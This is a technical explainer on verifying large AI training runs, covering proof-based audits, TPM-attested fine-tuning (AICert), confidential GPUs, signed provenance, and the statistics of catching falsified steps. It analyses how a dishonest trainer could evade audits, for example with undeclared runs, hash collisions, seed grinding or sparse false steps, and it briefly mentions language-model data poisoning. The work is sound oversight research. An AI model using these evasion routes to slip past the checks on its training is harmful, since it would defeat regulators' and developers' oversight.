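| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers in a row, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

For a run of 100,000 steps, the blueprint suggests 10,000 checks of the first kind, 500 of the second, 100 of the third and 10 of the last. Together they would cost about $326,000. Recursion would combine the proofs from a check into one file of about 200 kilobytes. The times assume that a GPU can prove a million equations a second, which Peigné and colleagues acknowledge may be optimistic.

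The saving comes mainly from sampling. An average step of this run costs $1,000 to train and $14,000 to prove. Full-step proofs for the whole run would therefore cost $1.4 billion, even though each proof checks only a sample of the operations.

The true figure could be much higher, because the estimate assumes that a step processes only 2,048 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations correspond to about 16 trillion tokens, or about 156 million per step over 100,000 steps. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a step, so proving a full step would take far longer than seven hours unless the verifier also samples among the many small pieces that the cluster divides each batch into.

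### Counting computation as the run proceeds

The trainer can add promises to its initial commitment, such as a limit on total computation, a ban on a certain type of training, or a maximum share of data that a public classifier flags. For computation, each step proof updates a public counter:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(A, t), with F(t) ≤ F_max.

F_step is the number of operations the specification implies for one step. Suppose a trainer promises to stay below 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and each step takes 3.8 × 10²⁰. The counter would pass the limit at step 26,316, and no valid proof would exist for that step. A regulator could therefore learn during a run that it was about to cross a threshold.

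The counter measures the declared run, so a trainer might try to do more work than it declares. Peigné and colleagues describe four ways to do this and how each would be detected.

| Hidden work | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | The Merkle tree of the weights has the wrong shape, so the trainer cannot open a requested weight |
| More layers | The gradient at the last declared layer does not match, and the servers exchange more data |
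| More data | Some steps use examples that are not in the committed dataset |
| More steps | The network devices count more exchanges than the chain has steps |

For extra data, let α be the real amount divided by the declared amount. If the verifier checks the inputs of Q random steps, it catches the trainer with probability

1 − α^(−Q).

Two checks are enough to detect a tenfold excess of compute 99 per cent of the time. For the same detection rate, a twofold excess takes seven checks and a 10 per cent excess takes 49. Because signs of excess compute are easy to test for, enforcing a compute limit might cost only $15,000 to $25,000 in proofs.

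That estimate assumes that the trainer's commitments reflect the run it is hiding. A more careful trainer could commit to a small, honest run and use most of the cluster for a larger, undeclared one. The committed weights would have the right shape, and the inputs would all come from the declared dataset. Only the network traffic would reveal the larger run, so the compute limit depends on the network devices, which still need much engineering work. A trainer could also do part of the training beforehand and declare the result as its starting weights, W₀, because the compute counter starts at zero whatever W₀ contains.

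### Thirty-six months and thirteen open problems

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or by mid-2029, whereas they expect specialised verification chips to take six to ten years.

Earlier assessments were much less hopeful. Shavit wrote in 2023 that such proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. Peigné and colleagues give the prevailing estimate, from Baker and colleagues, as a roughly 500,000-fold increase in the cost of training, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. Peigné and colleagues reply that this holds for systems that convert the whole computation to another kind of arithmetic and prove all of it, but not for zero-knowledge proofs in general. Their reply is fair, but the blueprint's figure of 2 to 10 per cent covers random checks of a run,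 whereas the larger figure covers a proof of the entire run. Under the blueprint, a single false step among 100,000 would usually go undetected.

Recent progress on inference, the use of a finished model, gives some support to the optimists. The blueprint says earlier proof systems could handle at most about 13 billion weights, but *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already described proofs for the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3. Those proofs took a great deal of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a system that handles a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens per second on one H100. Training lags far behind. The same survey's example of a training audit covers a model with only 11.2 million weights, and it proves only that each step limited the influence of individual examples and added the declared amount of random noise.

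The riskiest of the blueprint's thirteen open problems is proving that backpropagation, which computes the gradients, was done correctly. Earlier systems have produced such proofs for fixed-point arithmetic. zkDL proved each update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*. Nobody has done this for a complete language model in a GPU's native arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues set a first target of one million weights and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The blueprint's 36-month schedule depends on solving this problem, so it is more a research goal than a forecast.

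Three other problems concern the kinds of training that the blueprint leaves out.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts. The specification can't list in advance which weights a token will use, so the trainer would also have to commit to the router's choices and prove that the router picked the highest-scoring experts. These choices also change the layout of the network messages, which makes the taps' records even harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, both use this design.

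In reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data, the trainer would have to commit to the random seeds used for each answer and prove that the current model generated it. If another model scores the answers, that model needs its own certificate. Peigné and colleagues would start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

The blueprint assumes that the verifier can watch every link between servers, but when training spans several sites, different companies or countries may control parts of a long-distance connection. The records from their devices would have to agree despite delays and clocks that don't match, and some of the owners might lie.

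Hardware faults could complicate verification of even an ordinary dense run. At large scale, a GPU silently produces a wrong result about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. A run of ten million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, and each could make an honest step fail a bit-exact check. If the verifier excuses these failures, a dishonest trainer can pass off deliberate changes as faults. Peigné and colleagues hope statistical tests could distinguish faults from deliberate changes, but such tests would need better data on how often and in what patterns current chips fail.

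### Re-running the work on trusted hardware

The verifier could avoid most of these proofs by repeating sampled steps on a cluster that both sides trust, as Shavit proposed. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster whose computers the verifier supplies and operates, so the verifier can trust the results. The trainer guards the surrounding building and limits what leaves it, perhaps to a pass or fail, so its data and weights stay secret.

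A replay takes about as much computation as the original work, while by the blueprint's figures a proof of a full step takes at least 14 times as much. Replay needs no new proof of backpropagation and can tolerate small rounding differences, though this weakens security somewhat. Its difficulties are mostly physical. The verifier may need the same type of GPU as the trainer, and a government that controls the manufacturer could have hidden a backdoor in it. The verifier must also inspect the trainer's code for tricks such as weights hidden in the data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and expect the vast majority of the approaches they review to need years of research.

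The blueprint keeps the model and data on the trainer's premises, which might make it easier for rival states to accept. But it still needs hardware that both sides trust, because the trainer must be sure that the verifier's taps aren't being used to spy on it. A trusted cluster needs outside evidence too, because replays cover only declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest using network taps or power meters to check that the declared runs account for all the time the chips were busy. Neither approach would find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, so inspectors would still have to keep track of the chips.

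## A fine-tuning run certified by a security chip

Replays and proofs check the numbers in a training run. A verifier can also check what software the computer was running and which files it read and wrote, with help from a chip that most servers already contain. In July 2024, the startup Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, published AICert, an open-source prototype that uses this chip to certify fine-tuning. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented it as a step towards an AI "bill of materials", a tamper-evident list of the data, code and computation behind a model. The prototype is now mainly of historical interest, but newer systems for GPUs work in much the same way.

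### A register that software can only extend

The chip is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. It holds signing keys that the rest of the computer cannot read, and it has 24 small memory cells called platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only give the TPM a measurement, usually the hash of some file, and the TPM then computes

new value = H(old value ∥ measurement).

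Engineers call this extending the register. According to Microsoft's *TPM Replay*, the first 16 registers return to their starting values only when the whole TPM resets, which normally means restarting the computer. A register is therefore a hash chain with a known start, and the chip stores only the latest value.

The chain is useful because each piece of software measures the next one before running it. The firmware measures the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader measures the kernel, the operating system's core. A tampered bootloader can run any code once it starts, but by then the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's hash in the register.

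Nothing in this sequence measures the first piece of code. The documentation for Keylime, an open-source tool for checking such records, explains in *Attestation Security* that some physical servers have a separate controller that loads and authenticates the firmware. The TPM cannot check whether a measurement is accurate, so the verifier has to trust the firmware to report correct measurements.

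### Three measurements and a log

A toy version shows how the check works. The register starts at 0, and the TPM extends it by the rule

new value = (37 × old value + measurement) mod 1000.

The last two columns show what happens if someone alters the bootloader.

| Component | Measurement | Register | Measurement, altered bootloader | Register, altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | none | 0 |
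| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 85 | 329 | 86 | 330 |
| Kernel | 230 | 403 | 230 | 440 |

The verifier cannot recover the three measurements from 403, so the computer keeps an event log that lists them in order. On request, the TPM produces a signed statement of the register's value, called a quote. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the value in the quote.

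With the altered bootloader, the TPM signs 440. If the log still lists 412, 85 and 230, the verifier computes 403 instead and rejects the log. If the log lists the altered bootloader's actual value, 86, the results match, but 86 is not on the verifier's list of approved bootloaders. As with the earlier toy chain, real protection needs a hash function such as SHA-256, because collisions in the toy rule are easy to find.

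Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) recommends using the log because a wrong register value does not show which component changed. Some measurements also differ from one start-up to the next, even when nobody has tampered with the machine. After confirming that the log matches the quote, the verifier can check only the entries that matter.

### One run, from firmware to weights

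AICert uses separate registers for the stages of a run, as Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* sets out.

| Stage | What the register covers | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Firmware | 0 to 3 |
| Start-up | Kernel and the first files of the operating system | 4 |
| Start-up | Extra kernel options and system extensions, which must be absent | 12 and 13 |
| Server launch | Certificate that identifies the training server | 15 |
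| Before training | Base model, dataset and other inputs | 14 |
| After training | Output weights | 8 |

The trainer writes a configuration file that specifies the exact versions of a model and a dataset. The example in Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) uses TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, and a small file of instructions as the dataset. AICert then starts a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud from a fixed system image, and the machine measures its firmware and kernel as it boots. The image already includes the training container, a package that holds the fine-tuning program Axolotl, so the boot measurements cover the container too.

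The server next downloads the inputs and hashes them into register 14. It then runs Axolotl in the container, which has no outside connection and so cannot fetch other models or data during training. When training ends, the server hashes the output into register 8, requests a quote covering all the registers and returns the quote to the trainer as a certificate. The project's claim of "no slowdown" during training is plausible because the server hashes only before and after training, but the project gives no timings.

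AICert's verification software compares the start-up registers with known values. It has no known values for the inputs, the outputs or the server certificate, so Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* tells users to compare those hashes themselves. Some input files are hashed with SHA-1, an older function for which researchers published a collision in 2017. A trainer might therefore be able to prepare two files with the same hash, show the verifier one and train on the other.

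### What the certificate covers

A valid certificate shows that the machine loaded the approved software, and that this software recorded specific hashes for its input files and, after running the training program, a specific hash for its output. The link between input and output depends on that software, because a TPM accepts measurements from any program on the machine and cannot verify where a set of weights came from.

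For the toy run, the certificate would cover the starting weight of 16, the four batches, the training program and the final weight of 5, but not the weights in between. If a faulty GPU produced a final weight of 6, the certificate would contain the hash of 6 and would be just as valid. The chain connects pieces of software, and the whole training run is a single link whose arithmetic nobody checks. One advantage is that, since nobody repeats the run, rounding differences between GPUs cannot cause the verifier to reject an honest trainer.

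The certificate also records how much computation the run used, as counted by the training software. Mithril Security considers this more accurate than multiplying the GPU's top speed by the length of the run. The count, like the link between input and output, is only as reliable as that software.

Aguirre and Millet go further and claim that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning involved no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoor. Mithril Security warns in its more careful documentation that AICert does not audit the code or the data. As in Berghoff's scheme, someone still has to inspect the files behind the hashes. The certificate can show that a run started from TinyLlama's published weights, but not how TinyLlama's developers trained them.

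AICert worked only for fine-tuning, only on Azure and only with data publicly available online. No outside party had audited it, and its developers warned against using it in production. A software index that checked the project in May 2025 found no changes to the code since June 2024.

### Which companies the verifier must trust

AICert requires the verifier to trust several other parties instead of taking the trainer's word for what it ran.

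| Party | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|
| Mithril Security | The system image, training server and verification software contain no backdoors |
| Microsoft, as cloud provider | It runs the machines honestly and supplies a genuine TPM |
| Makers of the firmware, processors and GPUs | Their products work as described |

Mithril's code is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but Microsoft's part is harder to check. AICert uses a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip and typically runs in the hypervisor, the software a cloud provider uses to manage its customers' virtual machines. Keylime warns that there is no certification programme for virtual TPMs and that most no longer have a chain of trust leading back to hardware. The verifier usually has to rely on the provider's assurance that a virtual TPM behaves correctly.

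The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to the right TPM. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute a quote from its own TPM. Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, written for another of the company's products, noted that Azure provided no signed endorsement of the key.

Relying on the cloud provider is reasonable when a small company rents a machine to fine-tune a model. It makes much less sense for the largest training runs, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon all train models in their own data centres, where the company vouching for the evidence would also be the trainer.

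### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing reduces how much the verifier has to trust the operator. The processor runs a virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the hypervisor cannot read or alter it. The processor also signs a statement of what it loaded. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, in Intel's version, TDX, a protected module measures the firmware, and separate registers record the later stages of start-up. NVIDIA extended the protected area to its data-centre GPUs, which encrypt their links to the processor and sign reports on their own configuration. According to Keylime, most cloud providers still include some of their own software that the customer has to trust.

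*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used TDX and an H100 to certify both training and fine-tuning. Its certificates contain hashes of the dataset, the settings, and the input and output models, as well as the GPU's signed report. A large dataset does not fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change a record after the program has measured the dataset. The software therefore hashes each record when it is used.

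A hash chain would be awkward here because training programs usually read records in random order, and each order would give a different final hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply the hashes together:

h(d₁ ∥ 1) × h(d₂ ∥ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∥ n) mod q,

where q is a large prime. If three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7 and q is 97, the product is 105, which wraps around to 8 in any order. The record's number goes into each hash so that the operator cannot supply record 2 when the program asks for record 5. The product does not show the order in which the run used the data, so for that the verifier relies on the certified program and its settings.

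The first three rows of the table give the extra time that this hashing and certification took, compared with the same confidential machine without them. The last three give the overhead of confidential mode itself, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured on a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs.

| Task | Hardware | Extra time |
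|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | One H100 | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights | One H100 | About 2% or less |
| Preparing a dataset | One H100 | 60% |
| Training a dense model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit | Eight B200s | 13% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights | Eight B200s | 11% |
| Training the dense model, 8-bit | Eight B200s | 24% |

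Preparing a dataset has a high overhead because each record needs little other work. In the tests on eight GPUs, all the extra time came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange. An overhead of 13 per cent would lengthen a 30-day run to about 34 days.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at a confidential-computing company, tested only one server. In confidential mode, a network card cannot transfer data directly to a GPU's memory, so data sent between servers has to pass through their CPUs. The overhead is therefore likely higher for a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave certifying training across many machines to future work.

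Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some attested hardware. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the trend in such products has been to give up resistance to physical attacks in return for very low overhead. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their threat model. A cloud customer can rely on the provider to guard the building, but an inspector may be checking a trainer that owns the building and the machines, and so has physical access to them.

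Confidential computing makes it harder for the operator to interfere with a calculation, but does not check the result. Two designs add that check. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), ordinary accelerators do the fine-tuning at full speed and the trainer commits to each block of the work. A processor's protected area later recomputes a sample of the blocks. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model, the optimizer and the random numbers inside the protected area and sends only the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary GPU. The protected area then recomputes randomly chosen results. Both designs use replay, as does Training Witnesses, which relies on obfuscated software instead of hardware.

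### Signed records of a model's origin

The most widely used records today need no special hardware. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it has published in its own catalogue since March 2025. A user who checks the signature learns who published the files and that nobody has altered them since. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as the sources of the training data, though these would still be the publisher's own statements.

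*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains a model for a user and signs a record of the inputs, software and outputs. The user submits the model, a dataset and settings. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the run lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The platform's operator is the root of trust. Users cannot run their own code on the platform, because it could falsify the record. The prototype offers only a few approved types of training, all far simpler than training a language model.

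Certificates for separate stages can form a chain if the output hash in one matches the input hash in the next. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest joining certificates for data preparation, fine-tuning and use in this way. Sharif has proposed a common format in which each signed record refers to the one before. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit for discussion as a possible internet standard. In AICert's example, the chain would have to include a certificate for TinyLlama's original training. Without one, the base model's hash is a trusted root that the verifier accepts on the publisher's word.

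## What the seven designs share, and how likely each is to catch a false step

Each of the seven designs treats a training run as one or more links, starting from something the verifier accepts without proof. The designs differ in what a link contains, who checks it and what the verifier has to trust.

| Design | Trusted start | What a link binds | Who checks it | Who or what must be honest | What is revealed | Largest scale shown |
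|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | Random weights that pass a test, or a proved earlier model | Two checkpoints and the batches between them | Verifier, by replay | Verifier | Checkpoints and much of the data | Image classifier (ResNet-50) |
| Proof of training data | Weights drawn from a seed that depends on the data | Two checkpoints and an ordered segment of data | Verifier, by memorization tests and replay | Verifier | Checkpoints and data | 1 billion weights |
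| Verde | Model that the client specifies | Each operation in a step, with its inputs and outputs | Rival trainers, then a referee | One trainer and the referee | Model and data, to every trainer | 8 billion weights (fine-tuning) |
| Kaizen | Committed starting weights | Weights before and after, the batch and the previous proof | Anyone, from one proof | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | Commitments and the proof | 10 million weights |
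| Training Witnesses | Weights and optimizer state that the verifier knows | Fingerprints of both states and hashes of the batch | A program on the trainer's machine | The attestor | Fingerprints and searchable data hashes | 2.02 billion weights |
| 2026 blueprint | Committed starting weights of unproved origin | Hashes of the weights, optimizer state and layers, and a traffic tag | Verifier, from sampled proofs | Network devices | Hashes and traffic tags | Not built; slowdown measured at 7 billion weights |
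| AICert | Firmware, system image and published base model | Hashes of the inputs, software and output | Verifier, from a chip's signed statement | Cloud provider and software maker | File hashes; the data must be public | 1.1 billion weights (fine-tuning) |

### Every step or a sample

Kaizen and Verde cover every step. Kaizen's final proof certifies them all, while in Verde, by Arun and colleagues, a rival trainer repeats the whole run. AICert covers the software and files of the whole run, but not its arithmetic. The other four designs check the arithmetic of selected steps, which takes much less computation but leaves most steps unchecked.

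A verifier can also run a test that takes little compute on every step and replay only a few. Choi and colleagues test for memorization, and Nguyen and colleagues test statistics about the gradients. One of these statistics compares the average gradient with its spread. If a trainer flips the signs of gradients with severity s, the statistic falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest value, which is 64 per cent at a severity of 0.1 and 4 per cent at 0.4, so the test catches strong tampering. But none of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that copied genuine statistics. Only replay exposed the fabricated runs, so against a capable forger the verifier still depends on which steps it replays.

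### The chance of missing every false step

Suppose a trainer falsifies a fraction a of the steps and the verifier checks k steps at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − a, so the chance that all of them miss is

(1 − a)ᵏ.

This allows the verifier to draw the same step twice. If it never does, the exact chance for a run of T steps with m false ones is

C(T − m, k) / C(T, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a single false step, this is simply 1 − k/T. Xia and colleagues give figures for a 200-step fine-tuning run in which the auditor checks ten steps. The chance of detection is 5 per cent for one false step, 23 per cent for five and 41 per cent for ten.

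The next table shows how quickly 1,000 checks lose their power as false steps become rarer in a run of a million steps.

| False steps | Share of the run | Chance that 1,000 checks miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.0043% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

To detect cheating with 99 per cent probability, the verifier needs about 4.6/a checks, where a is the fraction of steps that are false. That is 460 checks if 1 per cent of the steps are false and 46,000 if one in 10,000 is. If a trainer needs only a fixed number of false steps, a longer run also makes it harder to catch, unless the verifier checks proportionally more steps. This may be realistic, because Liu and Sharma cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of bad samples. Many samples fit in one batch, so the number of false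 steps could be very small.

A false step also does not make later steps false. In the toy run, only step 2 was false, although every later weight was wrong. A verifier who replays single steps therefore has to pick the false step to catch it.

Replaying from a stored checkpoint makes detection more likely. Suppose the trainer of the 200-step run stores a checkpoint every ten steps and falsifies the third step after one of them. To check any step from the third to the tenth, the auditor must replay the false one, so eight of the 200 possible choices expose it instead of one. If the auditor checks ten steps, the chance of detection rises from 5 to 34 per cent, though each check takes up to ten steps of computation.

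The available measurements roughly agree with the basic formula. Nguyen and colleagues derived the same formula for fabricated segments and compared it with the detection rates in their experiments, which used networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve on uniform sampling by checking more of the steps whose reported loss or update size looked unusual. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. They also timed audits of a smaller model, using enough checks for a 90 per cent chance of picking a false step. Compared with uniform sampling, guided sampling cut the median time by 49 and 67 per cent for two learning-rate attacks, but took 38 per cent longer when skipped updates stayed out of the unusual group. They chose the number of checks knowing which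 steps were false, which a real auditor would not know. The trainer also supplies the reported losses and update sizes, so it can change them to make false steps look normal.

### Why the audit seed stays secret

The sampling formulas hold only if the trainer fixes its records before it learns anything about the draw. Otherwise, it could falsify only steps that nobody will check. If the seed came from the finished chain alone, the trainer could keep changing a harmless random value in the last record until it got a convenient draw. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average to get a sample of 1,000 that misses them all. Each attempt takes only some hashing, so a computer could make that many in moments. The public random value in Xia and colleagues' full protocol prevents such retries, as does the blueprint's secret seed. Peigné and colleagues also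 keep that seed separate from the one that sets the order of the training data, which the trainer has to know.

Predictable selection rules fail for the same reason, even when they direct checks to the most important places. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a proof system for inference that proves each layer of a language model separately and links the proofs with hashes. An auditor who cannot check every layer can start with those that affect the output most. In tests on three models, checking half the layers this way covered 9.6 percentage points more of the models' total sensitivity than checking a random half. But a provider that can compute the same ranking can falsify a low-ranked layer. Wang therefore requires the auditor to hide the selection or accept that detection is only probable, and makes no security claim for selective checking.

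### The blueprint's five-part bound

Peigné and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that the blueprint's verifier accepts a false run. In simplified notation, and leaving out two small corrections for the random-number generator and the verifier's signature, it is

error ≤ Tb + k[(1 − u)^L + LG(1 − v)^E] + (1 − a)^k + (1 + k)z + c.

Each part covers a different way for the trainer to escape.

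| Part | How the trainer escapes |
|---|---|
| Tb | It opens one of its commitments to two different values |
| k[(1 − u)^L + LG(1 − v)^E] | The verifier picks a false step but checks the wrong layers or numbers in it |
| (1 − a)^k | The verifier picks no false step |
| (1 + k)z | The proof system accepts a false proof |
| c | The trainer predicts the audit seed, or the seed's commitment fails in some other way |

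Here a is the share of false steps, u the share of false layers in a false step, and v the share of wrong entries in a false matrix. The verifier checks k steps, L layers in each step, G matrix products in each layer and E entries in each product. The quantities b, z and c are failure rates of the cryptography and should be extremely small.

Peigné and colleagues identify (1 − a)^k as the dominant term in the probability of missing every false step, where a is the fraction of the run that is false and k is the number of steps sampled. With 1 per cent of the run false and 1,000 steps sampled, this term is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. Better cryptography would not lower it, so they describe the scheme as "detection-grade".

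That figure also requires far more proving than the blueprint's headline budget allows. The suggested $326,000 programme of checks includes only ten full steps, and ten checks would miss fraud in 1 per cent of steps 90 per cent of the time. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14 per cent of the assumed training budget.

The programme of 10,000 single-operation checks makes up for this only when the fraud is widespread. A step of Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,646 large matrix products, counting 21 in each of 126 layers. If every product in 1 per cent of the steps is plainly wrong, the checks are almost certain to hit one. If only one product in each of those steps is wrong, the chance is about 4 per cent. An undeclared batch is similarly hard to catch with random checks, because every operation after the first input is computed correctly from the wrong data, but the verifier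 can direct its checks to the inputs.

The dominant term also stays dominant only while errors within a false step are fairly common, because the bound multiplies the chance of overlooking them by the number of sampled steps and the number of matrix products in each. If the verifier checks every layer, the multiplier for the last part of the bracket is 1,000 × 126 × 21, or about 2.6 million. The results below use the blueprint's 4,605 entries per product.

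| Wrong entries in a false matrix | Chance of missing them in one product | After multiplying by 2.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5% | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00025 |
| 0.3% | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 26,000 |

At 0.5 per cent, this term is larger than 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. Below about 0.32 per cent, it exceeds 1, which makes it useless as a limit on a probability. For attention, this happens at a higher percentage because the blueprint samples only 500 of its outputs. Even if 1 per cent of them are wrong, multiplying the chance of a miss by 1,000 steps and 126 layers gives about 830.

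The layer term has the same weakness. If half the layers in a false step are wrong and the verifier checks ten, it misses all the wrong ones about once in 1,000 times. Multiplying that probability by 1,000 steps gives a term of 0.98.

In these cases, the fault lies mostly with the method of proof. The bound adds up the chances of overlooking an error in each sampled step, as if one oversight were enough for the trainer to succeed. In fact, the trainer succeeds only if the verifier overlooks every false step it samples. If the draws are independent and the verifier overlooks a sampled false step with probability m, the chance of missing the fraud is

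[1 − a(1 − m)]ᵏ.

With m at 1 per cent, as in the last row of the table for a single faulty product, this gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, hardly worse than before. The sampling would therefore work well in cases where the published bound gives no guarantee. It remains weak against very sparse errors. If one entry in a million is wrong in a single product of each false step, m is 99.5 per cent, and 1,000 full-step checks would miss the fraud about 96 per cent of the time.

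### What the Training Witnesses theorem guarantees

Liu and Sharma's theorem limits the chance of accepting a run with k false updates to

ε(k) = ε̄ᵏ,

where ε̄ is the highest chance that any one false update escapes. Its value depends on what the update changes. A replay compares the whole optimizer state, so any change to that state escapes only if the draw does not select the update. At the main replay rate of 1 per cent, that happens 99 per cent of the time.

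If a trainer instead alters only weights, in a way that the fingerprint cannot see, the replay has to catch the change by comparing one random weight. A hidden change to one row alters at least l + 1 weights, where l is the number of directions in the fingerprint. In a model with N weights, the guaranteed chance of detection is therefore

0.01 × (l + 1) / N.

Liu and Sharma do not state how many directions they used. If they used 21 with their largest model, which has 2.02 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of catching a false step is 0.01 × 22 / 2,020,000,000, or about one in nine billion. Even 1,000 directions would raise it only to about one in 200 million.

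The table compares this worst case with broader changes, again assuming 21 directions, and rows of 2,048 weights.

| What each false update changes | Guaranteed detection, one update | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state | 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| Weights in every row, hidden from the fingerprint | 0.011% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Weights in one row, hidden from the fingerprint | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 9 million |

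The theorem must cover every possible false update, so its general guarantee is the one in the last row. A trainer would have to make about 42 billion false updates, many more than any run contains, before that guarantee gave a 99 per cent chance of catching one.

The measured detection rates are much higher because the experiments tested other kinds of cheating. Undeclared data change the gradients, which normally changes the optimizer's running averages, so the data attacks belong in the first row. Their high detection rates are good evidence that the system catches undeclared data spread over many updates, but the experiments did not test the theorem's worst case. A replay already recomputes all the weights, so comparing all of them, with some tolerance for rounding, might restore the 1 per cent figure.

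Even the first row offers little protection against a single false update. Liu and Sharma's figure of about 100 full runs to get a false one through is really the average number of false updates before the draw selects one. The average number of runs needed to hide m false updates is

1 / 0.99ᵐ,

which is 1.01 for one update, 1.1 for ten and 2.7 for 100. The trainer would not have to finish the failed runs either, because each draw follows its update at once. It could abandon a run as soon as the draw picked a false update. Registering every attempt prevents a second try, but the first still has a 99 per cent chance of success if the trainer needs only one false update.

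### When errors add up

In a full proof chain, the verifier checks every link, so a trainer with one false step must get a false proof accepted. It could attempt this at any link, and the verifier therefore adds up the chances of failure along the chain. Wang proves this for *NanoZK*. With 32 layers and a failure rate of about 2⁻¹²⁸ for each proof and each commitment, the total is at most

102 × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

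If a training run needed a million such chains, the chances of missing a false step would still add up to only 3 × 10⁻³¹. A verifier who samples 1,000 of a million steps has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a single false one. This much lower chance of a miss is the main advantage of designs like Kaizen, and it depends on every link in the chain being proved.

Numerical errors add up too, and their sum can matter. When a verifier accepts each link to within a tolerance δ, the effect on the final model depends on how later steps change the error. The toy rule halves any error at every step, so the total cannot exceed δ + δ/2 + δ/4 + …, or 2δ. In *NanoZK*, which approximates some operations with tables, the typical error less than tripled, from 0.00005 with one approximated layer to 0.00014 with twelve.

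Small errors matter more in training because they can accumulate over many steps. In Jia and colleagues' test of ResNet-20, the largest error in replaying a single step was 0.001 of the distance between two unrelated models. Over 78,000 steps, independent errors of that size would partly cancel and combine to about 0.28, while errors all in the same direction would add up to 78. The honest replay ended 0.955 away. A dishonest trainer can choose the direction of its errors, so a tight tolerance at every link may still allow a large change in the final model.

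### Honest hardware faults

A link can also be false when nobody has cheated. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a wrong result that a processor produces, without warning, because of a hardware fault. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains that such errors can get past the error-correcting codes that protect memory. Its researchers injected faults while pre-training a language model and found that an error in one place could corrupt the training.

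Reports from real runs give much lower counts than the blueprint's estimate of 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a frontier run. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. At the blueprint's rate, Meta would have had 200 to 2,000 errors in those 54 days, which amount to about 21 million GPU-hours. But Meta's six include only errors that stopped the job and were traced to silent corruption. The true number is probably higher, but these reports don't show how much higher.

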